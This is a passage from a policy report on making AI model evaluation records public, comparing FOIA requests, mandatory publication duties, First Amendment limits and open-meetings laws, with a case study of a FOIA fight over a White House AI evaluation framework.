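The letter's wording gives the group another basis for a challenge. The office wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. The order that governs classification has three levels, for information whose disclosure would cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage, and "grave damage" matches none of them exactly. This may just be loose drafting, but the group should ask which level applies, who chose it and when, because a classification made after the group's August 7 request would have needed a senior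 official's direction.

The Exemption 3 claim looks weak. It rests on the 2015 law protecting threat information supplied by companies, but government staff wrote the framework. The law might cover a passage that repeats a company's warning about a particular threat, but not a set of procedures.

The Exemption 5 claim of internal deliberation depends on whether the document was final, and the White House had said the framework was complete. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) gives the government some support, reporting that companies met on August 4 to review "the current draft". But if the July 31 document was a draft, a later version should exist, and the index doesn't list one. Either the office is withholding the final rules as deliberation or its search missed them.

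The government also cited the privilege for presidential communications, which is a bigger obstacle because it can protect final documents. The offices are subject to FOIA but can still claim this privilege for some of their records, so Hammond was too confident. In a 2013 case about the privilege's limits, a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development, partly because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. The AI framework was circulated even further, to companies outside the government, so the precedent should help Protect Democracy.

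### The draft order and the missing legal authority

The draft executive order is the record the government is most likely to withhold. It predates the signed order by nine days, and according to the index it includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel (the executive branch's legal adviser) about legal authority. Releasing such a draft could make officials more reluctant to put legal doubts in writing, which is the harm Exemption 5 exists to prevent.

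However, the government offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and listed no memo, opinion or statute adopted as the basis for either program. The signed order is no more specific, since Trump invoked only the authority vested in the president by "the Constitution and the laws of the United States".

That may be enough of a basis for a program that companies are free to ignore, and the administration can point to the order's ban on using Section 3 to impose licensing. The answer is less convincing if companies believe that refusing to take part would bring another export-control directive. The group could ask the offices to confirm in writing whether they have any other records on the subject. Under FOIA, the offices don't have to explain their legal position, but they must show that they looked for the records.

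### The trusted partners

The government has a stronger case for withholding the 28 messages than for withholding the framework. The office says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to it for national-security purposes. Businesses usually guard their customer lists, and a rival lab could use the names to poach clients. Disclosure would also show attackers which organizations have early access to a powerful hacking model, and therefore where they could try to steal it.

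The argument for naming the trusted partners is that, unlike ordinary customers, they were chosen with officials' help to get the model before everyone else. The public has an interest in knowing whether officials chose fairly. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* who had access to the framework and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. But Exemptions 1 and 4 don't take the public interest into account, so Protect Democracy can't get the names by showing that they matter. It could argue that a partner's name is no longer secret if the partner has announced its own early access.

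The group has a better chance of getting the messages with the names blacked out. Depending on what officials wrote, the rest could show how many partners they cleared, for which models and on what conditions. The office claims it can't reasonably separate any releasable text from the rest in any of the 30 records, which is surprising because 27 of them are emails. Even the almost blank pages from September revealed two officials' names.

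The form of the messages also raises doubts about the national-security claim. Officials should not send classified information by ordinary email or to people without clearance. If they sent these messages that way, they either did not consider the contents classified at the time or broke the rules on handling secrets. A judge could settle the point by asking how the office sent the messages and when it classified them.

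The 2015 law fits the names slightly better than it fits the framework, because the names came from outside the government. But a customer list is not obviously threat information, so the office would need to explain how the law covers it.

### What the search did not find

The index lists no GOLD EAGLE participation terms, although Protect Democracy had kept them in its narrowed request. Officials may never have written any down for the companies. That would be odd for a program that was already receiving reports of software flaws, according to the White House's July announcement. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse and was one of the defendants, so Protect Democracy has good grounds to ask which Treasury files staff searched and which search terms they used.

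The group has already lost part of what it wanted because of the delay. Congress extended the information-sharing law to December 11 before the public had seen the records, and they may well still be unreleased when it makes its next decision. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new frontier models between the requests and the refusal. When Bot Mutiny described the letter on November 6, it had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions.

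### From the rules to the results

A request for evaluation results would not necessarily meet the same refusal, and some results would be even harder to get. The NSA's scores come from a benchmark that is classified by design, and a developer's own tests may be confidential business information, especially if the developer submitted them voluntarily.

Requests for the renamed testing center's results look more likely to succeed. The center is part of the Commerce Department, not the White House, so the presidential communications privilege would rarely apply to its work. It also describes its job as leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may pose national security risks, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

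Protect Democracy did not send its requests to the center or the NSA, so the lawsuit can't show how either would respond. The natural next step would be to request the center's final assessment of one named American model and any instruction the center received in June to stop publishing. The center could still withhold material the developer supplied in confidence, but it would have to explain why it could publish an assessment of GLM-5.2 but not one of an American model.

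## Choosing between requests and standing publication

A standing publication duty could have spared Protect Democracy its request, its lawsuit and its twelve-week wait for a refusal, but only if Congress had listed the review rules among the records to be published. Under such a duty, everyone gets the same information on a known date, but officials don't have to publish anything the law does not list. Requesters can ask for records that no legislator foresaw, though they must wait for officials to decide whether to release them.

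### How well requests work

US agencies received 1,707,197 requests in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, a record, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). They finished the year with 339,671 requests past the legal deadline, also a record and 27% more than a year earlier. The work cost $661 million, or about $400 for each request processed, and fees covered 0.4% of the total.

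The Commerce Department, which runs the government's AI testing center, is doing worse than most agencies. The department's full-time FOIA staff fell by 25.6% in a year and its backlog grew by 39.6%, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from OGIS, the federal office that mediates disputes over requests. The testing center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a small part of the department. The Department of Commerce's *Fiscal Year 2025 Quarter 2* (2025) shows that NIST received 88 requests that quarter, completed 75 and had 232 overdue. At that pace, NIST would need about nine months to clear the overdue requests, even if it received no new ones.

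Agencies' overall release rates are a poor guide to how a request for AI tests would fare. In cases that reached a decision on exemptions, agencies released everything 19% of the time, part of the material 75% of the time and nothing 6% of the time. But the Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of all requests, and many of those come from people who want their own immigration files. The exemptions for classified and commercial information, which matter most for AI, together made up less than 1% of the exemptions that agencies claimed.

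Simple requests took 49 days on average across the government. At the Department of Education they averaged 171 days, according to Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates requests for journalists, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026). He writes that many reporters have given up on FOIA for anything with a shorter deadline than a book.

A few very old requests account for much of that average. The Department of Education's *2025 Freedom of Information Act Annual Report* gives a median of only 17 days. The department finished 161 of its 299 simple requests within 20 days, but 58, or roughly one in five, took more than 400 days. A requester has no obvious way to tell in advance how long the wait will be.

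According to the same report, the department closed 1,508 of its 3,916 processed requests (39%) as withdrawn, compared with under 2% across the government. Some of those requesters may not have meant to withdraw. The Department of Justice's *Annual FOIA Report Handbook* lets an agency count a request as withdrawn if the requester doesn't answer a letter asking whether they are still interested, provided the agency allows at least 30 working days for a reply. Requesters who are still waiting can avoid this by answering the letter.

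### Who makes the requests

Congress expected journalists to be the main users of FOIA. *FOIA, Inc.* (Kwoka, 2016) examined request logs from six agencies and found that most users at some of them were businesses.

| Agency | Share of requests from commercial requesters |
|---|---|
| Defense Logistics Agency, which buys military supplies | 95.6% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 79.4% |
| Food and Drug Administration | 74.9% |
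| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 68.6% |
| Federal Trade Commission | A little over a third |
| National Institutes of Health | A little over a third |

Later figures from three labor regulators, which Kwoka (2022) presented in testimony on fees in Oregon, range from 57% to 85%.

Some of these companies resell what they get. One firm, SECProbes, made 12% of all requests to the SEC, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work. The agency had labeled the firm as news media, and without it only 309 media requests remained. Other companies use requests to watch their rivals. The drug company Merck made 373 of the requests in the study, and more than 80% of them were about other people's FOIA requests. The Food and Drug Administration spent $33.57 million on FOIA and collected $327,075 from its commercial requesters, so taxpayers paid for nearly all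 of this research.

At other agencies, most requests come from people looking for their own files. Kwoka estimated that such requests for immigration files made up about 54% of all federal requests. News organizations make a minority of requests even where they are most active, with 30% at the office of the defense secretary and 12% at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

An agency that held AI test results could expect similar requesters. Rival developers, investors and firms that resell documents would have the money and motive to file early and frequent requests, and a small office would have to handle them in the same queue as requests from journalists. Kwoka recommends that agencies publish the records people routinely request, rather than keep businesses out. This takes away the resellers' product and leaves staff free for unusual requests. For AI, this means the agency should publish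 any record produced for every new model, such as the table of final scores, without waiting for a request.

### Whether invoking the law helps

A legal right to a record would add little if officials would hand it over to anyone who asked politely. In *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, Worthy, John and Vannoni (2017) tested whether a legal request works better than an informal one with parish councils, the lowest tier of English local government. In June 2015 they emailed 4,312 councils to ask for an organization chart, which could be as simple as a list of councillors and their roles. Half the emails, chosen at random, were freedom-of-information requests, and the rest stated that they were not.

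Of the 2,152 councils that received a legal request, 438 (about 20%) replied, compared with 9% of the other councils. The difference was proportionally larger for useful replies, with 9.4% of the councils that received a legal request sending the chart, compared with 3.1% of the others. The researchers had also asked councils to publish the chart, which the law did not require. Few agreed, and most of those had received a legal request.

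Citing the law roughly doubled the chance of a reply and tripled the chance of getting the document. Four out of five councils still did not answer an easy question that they had a legal duty to answer. The test was harsh because part-time clerks run most parishes, some emails probably went astray, and the researchers sent no reminders. When Grimmelikhuijsen, John and colleagues repeated the experiment with Dutch local governments in *Do Freedom of Information Laws Increase Transparency of Government?*, 76% responded and the legal request had a larger effect.

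An organization chart is harmless, and nobody has run a similar experiment by requesting contested safety records. The closest evidence Worthy and colleagues cite is a 2012 study in which Lewis and Wood sent 132 US federal agencies one innocuous question and one potentially sensitive one. More politicized agencies were less responsive, and agencies answered similar questions from a congressional committee far more readily. The White House's handling of the frontier-model framework fits that pattern.

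### Pozen's critique

David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia University, argues against relying on requests in *Freedom of Information Beyond the Freedom of Information Act* (2017). He calls FOIA "reactionary" both because agencies disclose only when someone asks and because he considers its political effects reactionary. He argues that answering requests drains staff and money from regulators, while the benefits go disproportionately to companies that can afford to ask. Requests also feed hostility toward domestic agencies, while strong exemptions protect national-security agencies and the law doesn't cover private companies. Pozen would rely more on publication and on internal checks such as inspectors general.

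Every part of that critique applies to AI. The civilian testing center would bear the burden of answering requests, the National Security Agency would refuse most of them, and the law would not cover the developers, who hold the best evidence.

One reply is that requests have value beyond the documents they directly produce. Seth Kreimer, of the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *The Freedom of Information Act and the Ecology of Transparency* (2008) that FOIA works together with leaks, official investigations, litigation and the press. His main example was the treatment of prisoners after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Campaigners learned from leaks and news reports what to request, and the records they obtained led to further questions that officials found hard to dismiss. Most of the effect came after the first response to the first request.

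Standing publication also depends on who decides what to publish. Iscor was willing to give its neighbors a summary of its pollution studies, but they needed a legal right to get the studies themselves. An AI developer or agency that chooses what to publish could likewise leave out the awkward parts.

Much of the delay may be fixable. Current proposals focus on AI, which could search for records, remove duplicates and propose redactions. Marshall would let AI acknowledge requests and sort documents, where mistakes do little harm, but would want agencies to test whether a tool speeds up responses before relying on it. In 2024 a subcommittee of the government's FOIA advisory committee called for guidance from the Department of Justice, which has not issued any.

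Pozen is right that publication should be the default. A legislature that wants the public to see safety scores shouldn't make thousands of people ask for them. His critique of relying on requests is less persuasive for the records that agencies and companies least want to release, because they would also keep those records off a publication list.

### What delay costs

Delay matters more for AI than for most subjects because the models change quickly. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a requester waits *m* months for a record, the model it describes will have a time horizon about 2^(−m/3.6)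 times that of the newest models.

The Department of Education's average of 171.5 days is in working days, because the Department of Justice tells agencies to count only those. That is about 240 calendar days, or nearly eight months, so the record would describe a model with about a fifth of the current time horizon. If the figure were in calendar days, the delay would be about five and a half months and the fraction would be a third.

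| Request | Working days | Approximate months | Tested model's time horizon, compared with the newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median simple request, Department of Education | 17 | 0.8 | 86% |
| Average simple request, whole government | 49 | 2.3 | 65% |
| Average simple request, Department of Education | 171.5 | 7.9 | 22% |
| Simple request that takes 400 days | 400 | 18.4 | 3% |

These figures hold only if the tested model was the best available on the day of the request and the trend continues. They also cover only one kind of ability, and a model with five times the time horizon on software tasks is not necessarily five times as helpful to someone making a pathogen.

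A late record can still serve as a baseline, as the old pollution studies did in Steel Valley. A decision memo also shows how a company weighs evidence, and that practice may change much more slowly than its models do. But a late record can't help a hospital decide whether to install the model this month or a legislator vote on a bill next week. Information for those purposes has to be published when the model is released.

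### What publication duties have achieved

Three American disclosure rules offer evidence on whether mandatory disclosure works. Each requires organizations to publish or file facts about their own conduct without waiting for a request.

In 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, Congress passed a law requiring industrial plants to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. It generally covers plants that have at least ten full-time employees and handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. The EPA publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. James Hamilton calculated in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day of its first release in June 1989. Konar and Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies with the largest stock-price drops later cut their emissions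 more than others in their industries.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999, but it is hard to say how much of that decline was real. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could reflect plants that had dropped below the reporting threshold and stopped filing. It is also hard to say how much of the real decline was due to publication, because other environmental rules became stricter in the same period.

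The polluters also report their own numbers, and the law lets them use reasonable estimates and doesn't require them to install monitors. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that plants reported. For lead and nitric acid, the monitors' readings followed Benford's law, a pattern in the leading digits of many sets of natural measurements, but the self-reported figures did not. Crude estimates could explain this without any lying, but it is a good reason not to trust the totals.

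Since the late 1990s, US water suppliers have had to send customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of health standards. Larger suppliers must mail the report, while smaller ones may be able to use a newspaper or notice instead. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) used that difference to study 517 Massachusetts suppliers between 1990 and 2003. Suppliers that had to mail their reports cut their total violations by 30% to 44% and their more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

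This is the most encouraging of the three results, though it comes from one state and from a comparison between larger and smaller suppliers, which differ in other ways. Two features of the design probably helped. Suppliers already had to test their water on a fixed schedule, so they could not avoid bad results by not testing. They also mailed the report to customers, with a plain statement of whether the water had met the standard.

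A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on a public website, normally within a year of finishing the main data collection. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. The median delay was 424 days. The government could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had never done so at that point.

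A publication duty can be slower than a request. If time horizons double at METR's rate, a test result published after 424 days would describe a model with about 7% of the newest models' time horizon. A one-year deadline would be far too long for AI even if everyone met it.

The trials law does have one feature worth copying, which is that sponsors must register each trial and its expected completion date. This makes missing results visible. DeVito and colleagues built a website that lists overdue trials by sponsor and calculates the fines the government could have collected. Under a request system, outsiders can't draw up such a list because they don't know which records exist.

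### Whether AI developers publish what they promise

The evidence on AI developers is thinner, and much of it comes from campaigners. Before California's law took effect, publication was voluntary and patchy. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers on how much they publish about their data, computing power, testing and users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

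SB 53 has since made safety frameworks and risk summaries compulsory. Developers must also follow their frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The leading developers do publish long reports at release, so the disputes are about what is missing. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had challenged an OpenAI release in February. The group alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but had not published them for its Astra models.

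That is a critic's allegation, and people can read a framework's promises in more than one way. Still, the allegation shows an advantage of publication duties. The group only had to read the company's published commitments and notice that a document was missing. It didn't have to file a request, wait for an agency or persuade a court.

Conclusions are also published more fully than the evidence behind them. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table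 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without those terms, readers would have seen a confident summary with no indication of how much evidence supported it. A publication law should give every outside tester the same right to disclose redactions and whether its findings depend on them.

Ziosi and colleagues explain in their Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 that the law aims to produce evidence about AI risks that legislators can use in later policies. Nobody can judge from scattered complaints whether it is doing so. California could publish a register that lists each frontier model, the documents due for it, the date each document was published and any later changes. A clerk could maintain the register, and outsiders could use it to measure developers' compliance, as DeVito and colleagues did for drug trials.

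### Would publication discourage testing?

A company that must publish bad results may prefer not to look for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) presents a model of this problem. In the model, mandatory disclosure helps customers use the information companies already have, but companies gather more information when they are free to keep bad news to themselves, so mandatory disclosure can help or hurt overall. The difference disappears if the company must pay for all the harm its product causes, because it then has its own reason to learn about the risk.

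Suppose a test costs a developer $2 million. It has an 80% chance of a good result, which adds $5 million in sales if the developer publishes it, and a 20% chance of a bad result, which loses $30 million in sales if customers find out. A developer that can withhold the bad result expects to gain $2 million from testing (0.8 × 5 − 2). One that must publish either result expects to lose $4 million (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 − 2), so it doesn't test.

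Lawmakers could make the test mandatory. In this hypothetical case, a penalty of more than $4 million for skipping the test would restore the incentive to run it, but California's current maximum for a single violation would not. Drug companies must run trials to win approval, and water suppliers must sample their water, so the law settles whether they test before any question of disclosure arises. The EU's AI Act also requires testing, while SB 53 gives developers much more freedom to decide what to test.

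Mandatory testing only partly solves the problem, because a developer can run a required test badly. It might allow the model one attempt instead of fifty, or withhold tools that a real attacker would have. The low score would be accurate but misleading, much like a Toxics Release Inventory estimate from a plant without monitors. The law therefore has to specify a minimum testing effort as well as a list of risks, and an outside tester should repeat some of the work. The law should also avoid a sharp threshold below which the duty disappears, given what happened in Massachusetts.

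The disincentive may be smaller in practice than in the example, because developers test partly to avoid disasters of their own and large customers ask for results.

### Can the law make a company publish?

In the United States, a publication duty must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. That protection also covers companies, and the outcome of a challenge depends heavily on what the law requires them to say.

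The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The US Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Under the test, a state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as telling shoppers which country their meat came from.

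The US Supreme Court narrowed the test in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The justices held, five to four, that the lenient test did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own and because abortion was controversial. They added that they were not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

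California then lost two cases over internet companies in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. Both are close enough to AI to worry a drafter:

- In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a duty to write reports on whether online services could expose children to harmful material. It held that the state was making companies give opinions on a contested subject and act as its censors.
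- In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court ruled against a duty to report to the attorney general on how social media companies defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The judges thought this went well beyond factual terms of service, because it made a company reveal its opinion on controversial categories of speech. California later agreed not to enforce those provisions.

Courts have since been more willing to allow laws that require factual reports. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report information about their prices and the reasons for large increases. In November 2025 it temporarily blocked a California law on reporting climate-related financial risks but let the state go ahead with one on reporting greenhouse-gas emissions. The court did not explain why it treated the two laws differently, but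 the result is consistent with a distinction between requiring a company to assess a risk and requiring it to report a quantity. xAI's pending lawsuit over training-data summaries also includes a free-speech claim.

For AI evaluations, the safest duty is to publish facts about a product the company sells: the score, the date, the number of attempts, and the failure rate of the safeguards. A duty to publish an existing safety framework should also be fairly safe. A duty to declare that a model "poses a catastrophic risk" is much more open to legal challenge, especially if the state supplies the wording. A rule on minerals from war zones in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo required companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The D.C. Circuit struck down that requirement in 2015, partly because it forced companies to confess moral responsibility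 for a war.

SB 53's summaries of risk assessments fall between these extremes. A challenger would compare them with the reports in *NetChoice*. The state would answer that whether a model can break into a power grid is a technical question about a commercial product, unlike whether a post is hateful. It would add that the law lets each developer use its own methods and words. The state has the better argument, but its case would be stronger if the law required developers to report results first and made their interpretation optional.

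Requiring companies to report privately to a regulator would not avoid the compelled-speech problem, since *X Corp.* concerned reports to the attorney general. An access request avoids it when the agency wrote the record itself, because no company has to say anything.

### Which records suit which instrument

Standing publication suits records that exist for every model, lose value quickly and can be described in a law in advance. Requests are better suited to records that are unusual, that require someone to weigh competing harms, or that no company would release voluntarily.

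| Evaluation record | Suitable instrument | When |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan and danger thresholds | Publication | Before testing, so nobody can move the threshold afterward |
| Scores, with dates, conditions and number of attempts | Publication | On the day of release |
| Overall failure rate of safeguards | Publication | On the day of release |
| System card | Publication, with every earlier version | On the day of release and at each change |
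| Outside testers' reports | Publication, with a list of redactions | Within a few weeks |
| Successful attack prompts | Request | After the developer fixes the weakness |
| Transcripts | Request for a sample | After release |
| Test questions | Request, mostly for retired tests | After the developer stops using them |
| Internal decision memo | Request | After the decision |
| The regulator's own analysis and letters | Request | Once the regulator has decided |

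The rows marked "request" apply only if a public body holds the record or the legislature has extended the right of access to developers. Where neither is true, the public can get records only through publication, so a country that relies on FOIA alone has a reason to lengthen the list of records to be published.

Requests and standing publication also work better together. A developer could publish an index of its evaluation records with its system card, giving each document's title, date and length. A requester could then ask for a seven-page memo by name instead of "all records concerning safety", and the agency could put the request in its faster queue. Requests can also lead to publication, because FOIA already requires agencies to post a record online, including an AI evaluation, once they have released it and received at least three requests for it.

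## Opening the meetings of bodies that review AI models

Publication duties and access requests apply only to information that someone has written down. If three officials agree in conversation to approve a model, there may be no record of why. Open-meetings laws let the public hear such discussions, or at least require officials to keep a record of them. In the United States, coverage depends mostly on how a body is set up and who sits on it, and these laws don't cover most of the federal bodies now dealing with frontier models.

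### The Government in the Sunshine Act

Congress declared in the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 that the public is entitled to "the fullest practicable information" about how the federal government makes decisions. But the act covers only agencies led by a board of two or more members, most of whom the president appointed to it with the Senate's consent. ACUS's *Government in the Sunshine Act* counts about 50 such agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission.

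Suppose Congress created a five-member commission to approve frontier models, with three members needed for a decision. The U.S. Code would require the commission to announce any meeting of three or more members at least a week ahead, with its subject and whether the public could attend. A majority of all the members would have to vote, on the record, to close any part of the meeting. Within a day the commission would have to publish each member's vote, a written explanation and a list of everyone it expected to attend, with their affiliations. Outsiders would therefore learn which developers were expected to send someone, even if the whole meeting was closed. The commission's chief lawyer would have to certify the legal ground for closing. Staff would normally have to keep a full transcript or recording for at least two years, and promptly release the parts that didn't need protection.

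Seven of the ten grounds for closing a meeting match FOIA exemptions, including those for classified information and trade secrets. The other three cover accusations of crime, premature disclosures that would, for example, frustrate a proposed action, and subpoenas, lawsuits and formal adjudications. None corresponds to FOIA's Exemption 5, which protects internal advice. The D.C. Circuit emphasized that omission in 1982, when it stopped the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from closing its budget discussions. The same ten grounds govern FOIA requests for meeting transcripts, so the transcript of a disagreement about a model could be easier to obtain than a staff memo about it.

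Congress could accidentally undo much of this by making each approval a formal adjudication, which resembles a trial, because the commission could then close every discussion of a particular model. A drafter who wants those discussions open should say so in the statute.

The act doesn't cover an agency with a single head, because one person can't hold a meeting. Digital Media Law Project's *Access to Federal Agency Meetings* contrasts the Environmental Protection Agency, which has a single administrator, with the Federal Communications Commission, which the act covers. The Commerce Department's AI testing center answers to one cabinet secretary, and the director of the National Security Agency alone decides which models are "covered". The act also doesn't cover a board made up of officials who serve because of their other jobs. The D.C. Circuit held in 1981 that the act did not apply to the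 board that oversaw federal loan guarantees for Chrysler, because the president had appointed its members to other posts and not to the board.

The Sunshine Act can work for a body that handles secrets. In the 1990s the Assassination Records Review Board decided which secret files on President Kennedy's murder to release. A briefing for its members told them to presume that meetings were open and to record closed ones verbatim. The same file contains a form for voting in writing, without a meeting, on whether to propose regulations under the act.

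### Outsiders who advise the government

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) covers groups that advise federal officials and include members from outside the federal government. These committees must have a charter and a fairly balanced membership, and must open their meetings and records to the public. Officials can close a session on the same grounds that the Sunshine Act allows.

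Drug regulation shows what open meetings can achieve. In April 2016 an FDA advisory committee publicly debated the evidence for Exondys 51, the muscular dystrophy drug in the *Seife* case, and more members voted against finding it effective than for. Anyone could hear the studies' main weaknesses that day, while Seife was still litigating over redacted details six years later.

Many committees are much less open. The Congressional Research Service found that committees closed 71% of their meetings in fiscal year 2014, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ). Many of those meetings were for scientists to judge grant applications, which makes the figure less troubling, but it still shows that closing meetings has become routine.

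Security committees can be partly open too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had an advisory committee under FACA whose 2023 charter put its cost at about $2.5 million a year, including the equivalent of ten full-time staff. The notice for the committee's 2024 meeting set aside only ten minutes for public comment, enough for three speakers at three minutes each. Most of the committee's cost would remain if it met in private.

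The secretary of homeland security can exempt a committee from FACA, and did so for the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The council brought officials together with the owners and operators of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure, according to DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023). The department closed it in March 2025 and announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in mid-2026. The notice for ANCHOR-CI, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, exempts the new councils from FACA because of "the sensitive nature of the subject matter". A former CISA official explains in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that such an exemption lets officials meet companies at short notice, choose members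 without balancing interests and skip FACA's public record-keeping. It doesn't exempt the councils' records from FOIA, though the official says people commonly believe it does. CISA must also post an agenda for each meeting, according to AFCEA, an association for defense and intelligence professionals.

A blanket exemption of this kind is hard to defend for AI, because FACA already allows officials to close any part of a meeting that would reveal classified information or trade secrets. The exemption also lets them keep the rest of the meeting secret and leave out critics.

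Some agencies avoid FACA without claiming an exemption by arguing that a group isn't an advisory committee. In November 2026 three watchdog groups sued the Pentagon over Project Meridian, a panel on future weapons whose members include Elon Musk, the head of xAI. They allege that the panel has met at least twice in private and must deliver its recommendations by January 28, 2027. Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), one of the groups suing, said in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) that the department was trying to portray the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service". POGO had warned about this gap long before, objecting in its *Public Comment Regarding ACUS Recommendations on Federal Advisory Committees* when ACUS dropped a 2011 draft proposal for Congress to end the exceptions for contractors and non-voting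 members.

### A stronger state law

Florida's Sunshine Law applies to state and local boards, and closes most of the gaps in the federal act.

| | Federal Sunshine Act | Florida's Sunshine Law |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest discussion covered | Enough members to act for the agency | Two members, on anything likely to come before the board |
| Voting in writing, without a meeting | Allowed | Not binding |
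| Grounds for closing a meeting | Ten general grounds, which the agency applies | Specific exemptions, each new one needing a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature |
| Decision taken at an unlawfully closed meeting | A suit under the act alone can't overturn it | A court can declare it void |

Florida's law also covers many advisory bodies. In 1983 the state's supreme court applied it to a university committee screening candidates for law school dean, because rejecting a candidate was itself a decision. By that reasoning, a panel that chose which AI models would get a full review would have to meet in public, even if someone else made the final decision.

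A drawback of Florida's law is that two scientists on the same board couldn't phone each other about a strange test result. The law also generally doesn't cover a single official who consults staff, so, like the federal act, it would not open the meetings of an office with one head.

### What openness does to discussion

Agency members have complained about the federal act almost from the start. ACUS's *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984) concluded that the act had made decision-making less collegial. Members who can't talk freely as a group tend to send messages through their staff, or to meet in pairs where two members are too few to trigger the act. Two are enough on a three-member commission, and one vacancy can cause much the same problem on a larger body.

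Agencies also make decisions by circulating documents and collecting written votes. When the Administrative Conference of the United States reviewed the Government in the Sunshine Act in 2014, 14 of 32 agencies surveyed said they settled more than three-quarters of their business this way. This is legal, and it leaves no discussion for the public to observe.

The act's defenders answer that agencies are evading the law and that this doesn't justify letting them meet in secret. In 1984, members of the public complained that agencies closed meetings on technicalities and that open meetings were hard to follow without the underlying documents. Most agency officials surveyed for the 2014 review said they could generally do their work under the act. ACUS thought banning written votes would be too disruptive, and instead urged agencies to publish the results of those votes and of closed meetings.

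None of this is strong evidence that the act made decisions worse. The surveys record the views of people subject to the law, and there are no comparable figures from before 1976 or from similar agencies the act doesn't cover. The voting figures count every matter equally, and a commission may reasonably vote in writing on routine business. Compliance with the formalities is easier to measure. GAO's *Government in the Sunshine Act Compliance at Selected Agencies* (1988) found that 43 of 47 meetings met the notice rule, but an agency can announce a meeting on time and still reach its decision before the meeting.

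Better evidence comes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which decided in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. Most members had not known that staff kept transcripts. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations, with experienced ones. After the change, the newer members came better prepared but took less part in debate, and the economists judged that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the loss of debate. Publishing a transcript after five years is very different from letting the public attend, so the result supports delayed publication more than open meetings.

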